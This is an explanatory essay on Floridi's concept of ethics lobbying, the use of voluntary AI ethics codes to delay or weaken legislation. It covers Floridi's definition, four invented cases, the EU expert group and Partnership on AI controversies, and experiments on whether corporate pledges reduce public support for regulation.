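# Ethics lobbying: using voluntary AI ethics to delay or replace legislation

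## What Floridi means by ethics lobbying

Ethics lobbying is the use of voluntary ethics to delay or prevent a law that ought to exist. The philosopher Luciano Floridi named the practice in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), mainly with the technology industry and its codes for artificial intelligence in mind. Suppose a parliament is considering a bill that would require companies to test hiring software for bias before they sell it. A company that sells such software writes to the committee in charge. It argues that it promised to treat job applicants fairly in a code of ethics it published last year, so a statute would only slow down a young industry. The committee shelves the bill for a year to see how the code works.

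Real companies have made arguments like this one. In *The End of an Era*, Floridi (2021) recalls meetings in Brussels in the years after 2004 where both managers and legislators supported self-regulation, meaning rules that a firm or industry sets for itself and no state enforces. He says Facebook wanted codes of conduct instead of legislation, for example to keep children under 13 off the platform. He objected at the time that giving parents more control should not shift legal responsibility away from the company. But he does not call Facebook's position ethics lobbying, and he thought self-regulation was worth trying.

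By the spring of 2019, more than 70 recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in two years, according to Floridi. One of his sources was the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies automated decisions. Almost all the documents in it were voluntary commitments, public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them, and only three or four gave any sign of oversight or enforcement. A year later, in *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) examined more than 160 documents and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten. These counts are good evidence that the codes were weak, but not that anyone used a code against a law, which is harder to establish.

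Floridi's article is a short editorial letter listing five risks that arise when organisations try to turn ethical principles into practice: ethics shopping, ethics bluewashing, ethics lobbying, ethics dumping and ethics shirking.

### Soft ethics, hard ethics and the law

Floridi supported self-regulation when he criticised ethics lobbying in 2019, but by 2021 he had concluded that law should replace it. His criticism is easier to understand with a distinction he drew a year earlier. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) uses "hard ethics" for the moral reasoning that shapes or challenges law. His examples include the campaign against apartheid legislation and the case for Iceland's law that makes employers prove they pay men and women equally. Because hard ethics includes judging the law itself, a person may be morally obliged to do what the law forbids. He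 calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the woman who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

Floridi uses "soft ethics" to mean what one ought to do beyond complying with existing law. In soft ethics, "ought implies may", meaning that whatever it recommends is already legal, such as paying employees more than the law requires. Soft law, by contrast, consists of codes, guidelines and recommendations without direct binding effect. Public bodies such as the Council of Europe issue a good deal of it. Floridi grants that hard and soft ethics are often mixed in practice.

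Lobbying can be legitimate under Floridi's scheme, and someone who lobbies for a good law, or to improve an existing one, may be practising hard ethics. Soft ethics excludes any attempt to change the law or get round it. A company stays within soft ethics if it obeys the law, follows its own stricter code and does not try to influence legislation. If its managers cite the code as a reason not to pass a statute, they are arguing about what the law should be, so "going beyond compliance" no longer describes what they are doing.

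Soft ethics also presupposes decent law, so Floridi thinks it is a mistake to rely on it where governments disregard human rights. In an earlier, shorter article, he extended the warning to the United States, where he said hard ethics was "precisely what is needed to change the current regulation". The longer article is milder on this point, but in both he treats the European Union as the right place for soft ethics because its laws normally respect human rights.

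### The definition, part by part

Floridi defines ethics lobbying as the malpractice of "exploiting digital ethics to delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and ..." or its enforcement.

Ethics lobbying involves exploiting ethics, so the lobbyist has to use something ethical in kind, such as a code, a set of principles, an advisory board or a pledge. A company that argues only about cost is not exploiting ethics.

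Floridi then names four effects: to delay, revise, replace or avoid legislation. A law is delayed when it arrives later than it would have, as with the hiring software. It is revised when it passes in a weaker form, and replaced when the code takes its place. "Avoid" is the broadest verb and seems to cover both a law that never passes and a law whose demands a company escapes. Floridi does not define each verb, and they overlap, since a long enough delay is a form of avoidance.

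The definition covers enforcement as well as legislation because a law can pass and still have little effect. For instance, a regulator might be lenient with a company that has an ethics board. Floridi also mentions firms that use self-regulation as an excuse for limited compliance, which likewise weakens a law already in force.

The last condition is that the legislation be "good and necessary". Without this condition, every appeal to a code in a legislative debate would count as malpractice.

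Floridi thinks the digital sector is especially prone to ethics lobbying because its companies can present ethics as an alternative to legislation in the name of innovation and economic growth. He thinks this argument is much harder to sustain in environmental or biomedical matters. The biomedical part of the comparison is easy to believe, since few people would accept a drug maker's code of ethics in place of the rules on clinical trials. But he gives no evidence for the comparison, and he accepts that the malpractice affects many sectors.

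He also raises the objection that ethics lobbying may be a poor strategy, because legislation tends to catch up sooner or later. He does not try to refute this, but replies that the tactic can do much damage in the short run even if it fails in the long run. It can delay necessary laws. It can help companies manoeuvre around the more demanding interpretations of existing laws, so that compliance becomes easier but drifts from the spirit of the law. It can also lead legislators to pass laws more favourable to the lobbyist than they otherwise would have.

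Floridi most stresses the harm ethics lobbying does to honest self-regulation. Ethics lobbying, or even the suspicion of it, can discredit every voluntary code, including the sincere ones. He regards this as a real loss because self-regulation, though it cannot replace law, can complement it in several situations. There may be no law yet, as with experiments in augmented reality. An existing law may need ethical interpretation, such as the "right to explanation" in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Or the law may permit something better left undone, such as fully automating a medical procedure with no human supervision, or fail to require something worth doing, such as improving working conditions in the gig economy.

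A voluntary code is most useful as a stopgap when there is no law yet, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from using the code to delay or prevent legislation.

Floridi proposes two remedies. The first is good legislation, well enforced, which he concedes is easier when the lobbying actor has less influence over lawmakers or when there is pressure from public opinion. But ethics lobbyists are trying to stop good legislation, so this remedy is easiest to use where they are least of a problem. The second is for critics to expose ethics lobbying by naming it whenever it occurs and distinguishing it clearly from genuine self-regulation. Floridi expects exposure to be more credible if it is part of a code of conduct for the whole industry, which has a general interest in keeping self-regulation respectable. That may hold when the lobbyist is a rogue firm, but it seems less likely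 when most of the industry would be glad to see the same bill fail.

### Neighbouring concepts

The concept closest to ethics lobbying is ethics washing. Floridi calls it "ethics bluewashing", on the model of greenwashing, and means misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation appear more ethical than it is. Bluewashing depends on a gap between appearance and conduct, so a company can do it simply to win customers, even when no law is in prospect. A company that lobbies against a law by using a code it follows scrupulously is not bluewashing.

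Other writers use "ethics washing" more broadly. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) applies the term to companies that adopt the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation, which makes ethics lobbying a part of ethics washing. It quotes an ethnographer of Silicon Valley who routinely heard ethics described at industry events as self-regulation needed to "stave off" government rules. Ben Wagner also describes corporate self-regulation as a strategy to avoid regulation. Floridi's narrower terms are more useful for testing particular cases, because showing that a code is hollow does not prove that it held back a law.

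Ethics shopping means picking the ethical principles that fit what one already does. It can help with ethics lobbying, since a firm with many principles to choose from can select those that sound most like the bill it dislikes. Floridi's other two risks are less closely related to lobbying. Ethics dumping is exporting research that would be unacceptable at home to places with laxer rules, then importing the results. Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work in contexts where one mistakenly thinks the return on it is lower.

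Ordinary lobbying uses different arguments from ethics lobbying. A trade association might argue that a bill is expensive or unworkable, but it doesn't offer to adopt voluntary ethics if legislators hold off on regulating.

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count it as capture only if the industry, by its own intent and action, turns regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". Capture in this sense requires a regulation, whereas ethics lobbying can succeed completely if none is ever passed. The two overlap when a company uses its ethics code to get a law softened or its enforcement relaxed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), discussing AI and large technology companies, quotes a looser definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which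 capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Ethics lobbying would be one form of capture under that definition. *Law Proofing the Future* also warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture instead.

### Four invented cases

All four of the following cases are invented.

The founders of a company that makes face-recognition cameras might adopt a strict code because they believe in it, and never speak to a legislator. If members of a parliamentary committee then read about the code in a newspaper and drop a good and necessary bill, the public loses exactly what it lost in the hiring-software example. But the founders have exploited nothing, so "malpractice" is hard to apply to them.

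Suppose legislators propose that messaging companies store every private message for ten years in case the police want it. A company replies that its own code already commits it to answering lawful police requests, and the bill fails. If the bill was bad, this was not ethics lobbying, even though it looks just like it from the outside, and even if the managers cared only about the cost of storage.

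Suppose a company faces a bill that would require a licence for medical AI, and it asks instead for a law that requires only an annual report. If its managers argue that a licence would cost too much, that is ordinary lobbying. If they argue that their ethics code already secures what a licence would, they are using ethics to get a weaker law, and Floridi's worry about legislation "more favourable to the lobbyist" fits well. Whether this counts as ethics lobbying still depends on whether licensing was necessary or an annual report would have been enough.

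A government could apparently commit this malpractice itself, by using pledges to escape a duty to legislate. Floridi's definition is not limited to any particular actor, and elsewhere in the article he writes of a lobbying actor "private or public". But a government that prefers pledges is not necessarily committing the malpractice. Discussing a House of Lords report on AI, Floridi had written that it may be preferable to foster an ethical approach within current legislation "instead of promoting a set of new laws". If a minister who dislikes regulation, without being lobbied, invites ten AI companies to sign a set of promises and announces that there will be no bill, whether the minister is following that advice or abusing it depends on whether the country needed the law.

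Whether conduct counts as ethics lobbying depends on whether the legislation at stake is "good and necessary", but Floridi supplies no test for either word and does not say who decides. The two conditions are separate. A well-written bill can be unnecessary because it duplicates an existing law. Legislation can also be needed when the only bill before parliament is bad, and it is unclear what the definition implies for a company that uses its code to fight that bill. Two observers might agree on every fact about a company's conduct and still disagree about the label because only one of them wants the law. The charge of ethics lobbying also cannot serve as an argument for the law, because anyone who makes it has already assumed that the law was good.

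Carpenter and Moss face the same problem with "the public interest" in their definition of capture. They don't claim to solve it, but they ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The same standard can reasonably apply to anyone who alleges ethics lobbying.

Floridi also leaves unclear whether ethics lobbying must be intentional. "Exploiting" and "malpractice" both suggest a purpose, but "to delay" can state either an aim or a result, and he does not write "in order to" here, as he does when defining bluewashing and ethics shopping. He also remarks that a malpractice often results from a misjudged solution or a mistaken opportunity, so a person could presumably fall into one in good faith. If the definition depends on purpose, a failed attempt counts as ethics lobbying and the sincere camera makers' conduct does not. If it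 depends on result, the reverse is true. Carpenter and Moss require intent as well as action for capture, and accept that they may miss some real cases as a result.

"Plausibility, however, lies quite a distance from proof", Carpenter and Moss write of accusations of capture. A son who quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, and the quarrel is no ground for a conviction. A company with a glossy code and a dislike of regulation is in much the same position. Four questions help to separate suspicion from proof in any alleged case:

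1. Was a law, or the enforcement of one, in prospect? A code that appears when nobody is proposing to legislate may be vain or useless, but there is little for it to delay. A credible threat of legislation is enough; a formal bill is not required.
2. Did anyone offer voluntary ethics as a reason against that law or its enforcement? Letters, testimony and meeting records can answer this without a view into anyone's mind. The mere existence of a code cannot.
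3. Was the law good and necessary? The accuser has to argue this openly, on grounds that someone who opposes the law could contest.
4. Did the offer change the outcome? Bills also die because of elections, crowded calendars and plain opposition. If purpose is enough for ethics lobbying, a "no" here means an attempt that failed; if the definition requires a result, it means there was no ethics lobbying at all.

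## The case against AI ethics as a substitute for law, and the replies

Critics made much the same complaint before Floridi named it. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics because it was easier than regulation. He calls the essay, which is only a few pages long, a "provocation". In a note, he credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

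### Wagner's argument

Wagner argues that policy makers agree something must be done about technology but can't say what, so ethics looks like a concrete policy. It also gives meaning to the self-regulation that companies already practise. He blames both governments that are "unable or unwilling" to regulate and the companies that welcome the alternative, but concedes that this picture is unfair to many people who think hard about the ethics of technology.

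Wagner then argues that a framework meant to go beyond the law can become an opportunity to ignore it. His example is a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been through a scandal for receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. By his account, she blamed the British government. This is a single anecdote, and he paraphrases her instead of quoting her. It illustrates ethics washing better than ethics lobbying, because nobody in it is trying to stop a bill or make a regulator more lenient.

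Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it didn't simply call for technology companies to implement those rights. A person can go to court over a right, but if that right appears only as a principle in a voluntary guideline, nobody has legal recourse when a company violates it. Wagner calls the results "potential fundamental rights". The Commission threatened stricter regulation but didn't specify what would trigger it or what the law would contain. Wagner infers that the principles would become law only if companies violated them often and in public, which would seem to give anyone who wanted them enforced a reason to break them.

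The complaint about the missing trigger seems right to the extent that a threat of regulation works better when companies know what would set it off. The complaint about rights needs qualifying, because the guidelines took nothing away from the Charter, so existing claims under it survived. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, and people lacked a law that applied its rights to companies' use of AI. As a forecast, the argument looks too gloomy about the EU, since the Commission proposed such a law in April 2021. But AI scandals had been in the news for years by then, so the timing doesn't refute the argument.

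Wagner doesn't want to abandon ethics. He distinguishes "thin" from "thick" approaches to governing technology, and a thick one must meet at least six criteria, whether it appeals to ethics or to human rights:

1. It involves everyone with a stake in the technology early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent oversight from outside, though not necessarily by a public body.
3. It makes clear how and why decisions were taken.
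4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
5. It does not let ethics take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

According to Wagner, DeepMind's efforts and the Commission's plans both fell short on many of these criteria, while the GDPR came close to a thick approach. The criteria are a good test of whether a code is serious, but less useful for detecting ethics lobbying. The sixth covers existing law but not bills, so a company could meet nearly all of them and still tell a parliamentary committee that its code makes a statute unnecessary. Only the fifth might rule that out, and only if the statute protected a fundamental right.

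### Metzinger and the EU expert group

The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group to write its guidelines, which the group presented on 8 April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the group's few ethicists. He told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They ran workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

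The published guidelines do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They refer to "concerns" and to tensions between principles that developers should weigh. Metzinger says industry representatives pushed for the change. In a later EUobserver article, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), he adds that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed.

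Companies were well represented. Klöver and Fanta count 52 members, of whom four were experts in ethics and 23 represented companies, or 26 if lobby associations are included. EUobserver counts 56 members, with 26 from business and six from civil society.

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who directed the technology industry's European trade association, saw the group differently. In her statement in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" and said its members had worked hard to find consensus. She issued the statement on the day the guidelines came out, and it doesn't mention Metzinger or red lines. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, says Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on that claim to Klöver and Fanta.

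Metzinger's account of what happened in the group is fairly strong evidence, because Pachl supports it and the final text is consistent with it. His explanation of why it happened is weaker. He used "ethics washing" for what Floridi calls ethics lobbying. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. But a company might object to the term "non-negotiable" because it fears that a list of forbidden uses would become the first draft of a law, wants to sell one of the products on the list, or thinks the list is badly drawn. His testimony doesn't establish which of these reasons applied.

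The threat to leave doesn't settle the question either, because Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and another ethicist in the group, Virginia Dignum, also threatened to withdraw. They objected to a passage on long-term risks, such as machines that develop consciousness, which was then reduced to a footnote. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment and suspicion of industry. But he and Metzinger had worked together on draft text that the group didn't use, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

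There is some evidence of delay. The group also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, and it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta say this suited DIGITALEUROPE and its members. That may well be true, but they attribute the pause to a deadline and don't say that industry asked for it.

A paper that the association published later that year comes closer to the evidence a critic would need. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) urged legislators to assess specific problems carefully before "proposing new prescriptive rules", then immediately cited the pilot phase of the voluntary ethics guidelines. But its main argument was that existing EU law already covered a good deal, which is ordinary lobbying. By June 2020 DIGITALEUROPE (2020) was proposing a "balanced yet effective" regulatory framework of its own.

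In an op-ed partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines vague, short-sighted and a compromise of which he is "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. Like Wagner, he accused politicians too of staging ethical debates as a substitute for regulation.

### Ochigame and the Partnership on AI

A second insider's account came from the United States, where Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame's essay *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) argues that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" as part of a strategic effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and that universities made the effort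 respectable.

Ochigame distinguishes three legal possibilities for any technology: no regulation, which leaves ethical principles voluntary; moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that don't cost companies much profit; and restrictive regulation, which limits or bans the technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third, and Ochigame thinks talk of "fairness" and "bias" lets them do so. In 2019, for example, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans on facial recognition. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

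Ethics lobbyists don't always want to avoid legislation altogether. Ochigame notes that big companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance teams and smaller competitors can't. In Floridi's terms, Microsoft would be trying to revise or replace legislation, though this is ethics lobbying only if a ban was necessary.

The essay's most detailed example is about bail in California. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and the Media Lab was a member. The Partnership said it was "not a lobbying organization". In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10, a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to assess which defendants to jail before trial. The staff wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation".

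Ochigame and three colleagues objected because the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could fix, while their research had led them to oppose these algorithms altogether. The final statement set out minimum requirements for responsible use. It also noted that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession". Ito privately complained to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

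These documents are good evidence that an industry-founded body tried to influence legislation and preferred technical adjustments to prohibition. They do little to show that it acted out of self-interest, because, as Ochigame says, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold bail algorithms. The bill also would have expanded the use of algorithms, so the Partnership was not trying to stop a restriction on AI. The statement's effect is unknowable because California's voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum before it took effect.

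Ochigame also reports a meeting in which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and the Partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither responded to The Intercept's requests for comment. If they were sincere, a project started in good faith can end up serving as an excuse, and looking for a plan at the beginning would miss it. Ochigame allows for this, claiming that the corporate effort succeeded "regardless of individual actors' intentions". But that success was in shaping academic research, and the essay doesn't identify a law that failed because of it.

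### Guidelines and research money

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compares 21 major guidelines, also uses the Partnership as an example. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, asks whether such guidelines affect how people develop AI, and answers, "No, most often not." He says that industry guidelines give legislators the impression that self-governance is enough, and that companies can cite their membership of the Partnership whenever they need to stifle interest in binding law.

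Hagendorff's comparison of 21 guidelines supports part of Ochigame's argument. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of them, and he observes that the most popular values are those for which engineers have or could develop technical fixes. A company can meet such demands and keep selling the product. Hagendorff's claim about the message legislators receive is plausible, but his comparison doesn't test it because he studied only the guidelines.

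Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, was more worried about companies' influence on research. In a *Nature* column quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, he accepts that companies' input is "essential", but says they must not keep the power they have gained to frame research on how their systems affect society. He wants public money for independent research, and wants governments to insist that companies share enough data to be held accountable. If Benkler is right, companies could influence a law long before anyone drafts it, by funding the experts whom legislators will later consult. This would be very hard to prove in any particular case. Benkler's own centre and the Media Lab anchored the $27 million AI ethics fund that Ochigame criticises.

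### Bietti on "ethics bashing"

By 2020 some philosophers thought the criticism had gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti grants that companies have "weaponized" ethics in support of deregulation and self-regulation. But Bietti argues that critics wrongly equate ethics with the boards and codes that companies set up in its name. Ethics bashing is the resulting dismissal of moral philosophy as a public relations tool, a rival to political action, or ivory-tower talk about practical problems.

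Bietti sees ethics as a way to inquire into what people should do, which can help to evaluate competing policies. It doesn't favour self-regulation, since a philosopher who asks whether a company should write its own rules is doing ethics and may conclude that it shouldn't.

This seems clearly right, and most of the critics' own arguments depend on it. Ochigame opposes bail algorithms because arrest records reflect past policing and a person's freedom shouldn't depend on a score. That is a moral argument for changing the law, which Floridi calls hard ethics. Calling a law "good and necessary" requires an argument of this kind. Wagner isn't an ethics basher either, since one of his complaints is that ethics suffers when people use it as a substitute for regulation.

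Some versions of the argument are cruder. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) says that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, and that it is "ridiculous" to think "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics. If that were true by definition, no company's conduct could count against it.

Bietti's defence of philosophy largely leaves the problem of funding unsolved. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, argue that AI ethics depends financially on the companies it is supposed to hold to account. They partly include themselves in the problem. Their 9,000 Australian dollars in funding came from a learned academy, not a company, but they admit noticing that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, thinks the real dispute is over what "ethics" includes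 and who gets to define it. A philosopher can agree with Bietti about what ethics is and still worry that companies will mostly pay for the parts that don't threaten them.

### Floridi's change of mind

In 2019, when Floridi still supported self-regulation, he answered critics of the EU guidelines by saying that both law and ethics were necessary. He argued that the guidelines presupposed EU legislation, and that ethics could help shape new laws, for instance on facial recognition, or offer guidance where no laws existed.

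He was defending work he had taken part in as a member of the expert group. While he served on it, he joined an advisory council on AI that Google announced in 2019 and cancelled about a week later, after a public outcry over its membership. EUobserver reports that Google and Microsoft funded his lab at Oxford, and that he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. He replied that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". The funding is a reason to check his judgments about industry against other evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

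In 2021 Floridi wrote that the era of self-regulation was over and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better". He cited Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal and called Google's council, on which he had agreed to sit, "blatantly ill-conceived". He also argued that hundreds of AI codes had shown the "embarrassing vacuity" of self-regulation. He still thought self-regulation had been reasonable to try, and he still saw a role for soft ethics.

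Floridi says self-regulation failed because companies largely ignored society's invitation to regulate themselves. Their leaders, he says, were unwilling or unable to change deeply ingrained habits. The critics Wagner and Ochigame think self-regulation worked rather well for companies, because it kept legislation away. Both explanations can be true of different companies, or of different people in the same company. The difference matters for assigning blame, but either explanation is a reason to legislate.

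He made an exception for the expert group. Although industry had taken part, he called it "not a collaboration to regret" because, in his view, the group supplied the ethical framework for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. EUobserver, which is otherwise critical of the group, reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal used five of the guidelines' seven principles. This counts against the view that the group's work merely delayed legislation, and any companies that joined to prevent a law did not succeed.

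The EU's ethics guidelines may still have delayed the AI Act or influenced what went into it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, says the industry used the expert group to influence the Act while also lobbying to assess its own high-risk systems. Pachl thought the group's recommendations on regulation were "rather watered-down". Two of its ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its 2020 White Paper, a step towards the law. Their complaint makes the group sound less influential than Floridi or Corporate Europe Observatory suggests. The 2021 proposal banned some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, even though the guidelines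 had dropped the red lines. It's much harder to say whether the Commission would have banned more, or proposed the law sooner, if it hadn't asked for ethics guidelines first.

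## Whether voluntary restraint reduces support for regulation

A single case rarely shows whether voluntary ethics held back a law, because nobody can observe what would have happened in European politics without the expert group. Researchers can answer part of the question with experiments in which they tell some people that companies have restrained themselves, tell others nothing, and compare how much the two groups want a law. The published experiments cover topics such as pesticides, plastic and eggs, and there appear to be none on pledges by AI companies.

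### How a pledge could affect support for a law

The claim that a pledge held back a law is a causal one. A pledge could have this effect if it is stricter than the current rules but weaker than the proposed law. Once companies are keeping the pledge, passing the law would bring a smaller improvement than before, because companies are already doing more than the current rules require. The law would still take as much money and effort to pass and enforce, so some people who thought it was worthwhile may now think it isn't.

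In the hiring-software example, suppose the current rules require no tests for bias, the bill would require an independent test before every sale, and the companies promise to run their own tests once a year. Someone who supported the bill because nobody was testing would then have less reason to support it. That can be a reasonable response to a sincere promise. But Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that firms can also use modest voluntary rules as a political strategy to forestall stricter public ones.

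A pledge could also increase support for the law. If companies test their software every year, it becomes harder to argue that testing is impossible or too expensive. The announcement may alert people to a problem they had never thought about. Companies that already pay for tests may want their competitors to pay too. Drawing on earlier research, Dana and Nadler (2019) note in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that some firms might even adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs.

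These effects might also roughly cancel out, as Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) predicted in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts). They suggest that voluntary efforts can change how people see the company's credibility, the seriousness of the problem, and the need for regulation and its feasibility. They expected a small overall effect that depends heavily on context, because these changes can either raise or lower support for regulation.

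### Experiments on environmental rules

The best evidence that pledges reduce support for laws comes from experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. They asked activists, members of the public and government officials about regulation on six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink, and tested how each group responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes.

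Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The result for officials matters most for ethics lobbying, because officials are closer to making the rules. If this result holds outside the experiments, an industry could weaken officials' demand for a strict law with a promise that requires fairly little of its members.

The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined, plausibly because a law would add less if no firm stayed outside the programme. This suggests that one company's ethics code will reduce support for a law less than an industry-wide promise would, unless the company dominates its industry or people mistake its code for the industry's normal practice.

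The main limits of these experiments are that they used hypothetical scenarios, covered only the environment, and measured opinion instead of legislation. An official who becomes less keen on a law may have voted against it anyway. In real life, people also rarely learn that every firm in an industry has acted. They are more likely to hear about a promise from the company that made it and from critics who doubt it.

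### Experiments with real companies

Kim and colleagues used real efforts by large companies in two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, designed to be representative of the US population. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

Their first experiment was about Coca-Cola and "bottle bills", which make customers pay a deposit that they get back when they return the bottle. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others didn't. The researchers also told some participants that the company supported such a bill, told others that it opposed one, and told the rest nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

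The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved people's view of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but didn't make the company meaningfully better at persuading them for or against the bill. This is close to a direct test of one way ethics lobbying might work, in which a company earns a good reputation and then uses it to campaign against a law. The strategy didn't work for Coca-Cola with the public, but the result may not hold for other companies or audiences.

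In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because people were less likely to have fixed views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make them more credible. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation still rose, by about 3 points out of 100 in comparisons between different people and about 5 in comparisons of the same people's answers.

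People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. This is consistent with the two effects partly canceling out, though this kind of analysis can't establish that those beliefs caused the change in support.

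Malhotra and colleagues saw the strongest effects when a whole industry acted, so a single company's efforts might be too small to matter. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the industry-wide test and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether the information had registered as intended, support fell by less than 2 points, and that result was only marginally significant.

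This seriously weakens the claim that pledges greatly reduce public support for laws. It weakens the claim about activists and officials less, because Kim and colleagues tested neither group. They acknowledge that their experiments reveal little about whether voluntary efforts help firms that lobby regulators directly, or persuade activists to campaign for corporate changes instead of laws. They conclude that there is little substance to the critique that voluntary efforts "necessarily" crowd out public support. That seems right, but the case against ethics lobbying only requires the effect to occur sometimes, and depends mostly on whether it occurs among legislators.

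Dana and Nadler tested whether companies' announcements that they were adopting practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs changed public support for laws requiring those practices. In their two studies, the announcements could increase support, but the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe it as a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. One possible reason is that conservatives who distrust regulation are reassured when a business has already accepted the practice. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they inform the public about a proposed law.

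Swiss research suggests that the effect of voluntary efforts depends on whether people believe the company. According to NRP 73 (2021), the research programme that included the project, a team led by Thomas Bernauer at ETH Zurich found that substantive private efforts can reduce public support for regulation, but are unlikely to change it if someone accuses the companies of greenwashing. This gives some support to Floridi's proposal that critics should expose ethics lobbying. It also gives critics a reason to make the accusation even when it is false, which would hurt companies whose efforts are genuine.

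*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that measured behaviour as well as opinion. Researchers offered people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The offer didn't reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for climate regulation, and may have increased support slightly. A replication in the United Kingdom had similar results. But the experiment is about whether people who do something green themselves feel they have done enough, and they might react quite differently to a company making that claim about itself.

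Voluntary restraint looks unlikely to reduce the general public's support for regulation by much. It could plausibly reduce support among officials and activists when a whole industry adopts it, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one set of hypothetical scenarios.

### What people want for AI

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Floridi thought companies could present ethics as an alternative to law much more easily in digital matters than in environmental ones. If he is right, the environmental experiments may underestimate the effect of AI pledges. But people may also be more suspicious of AI companies than of a supermarket that promises to protect bees.

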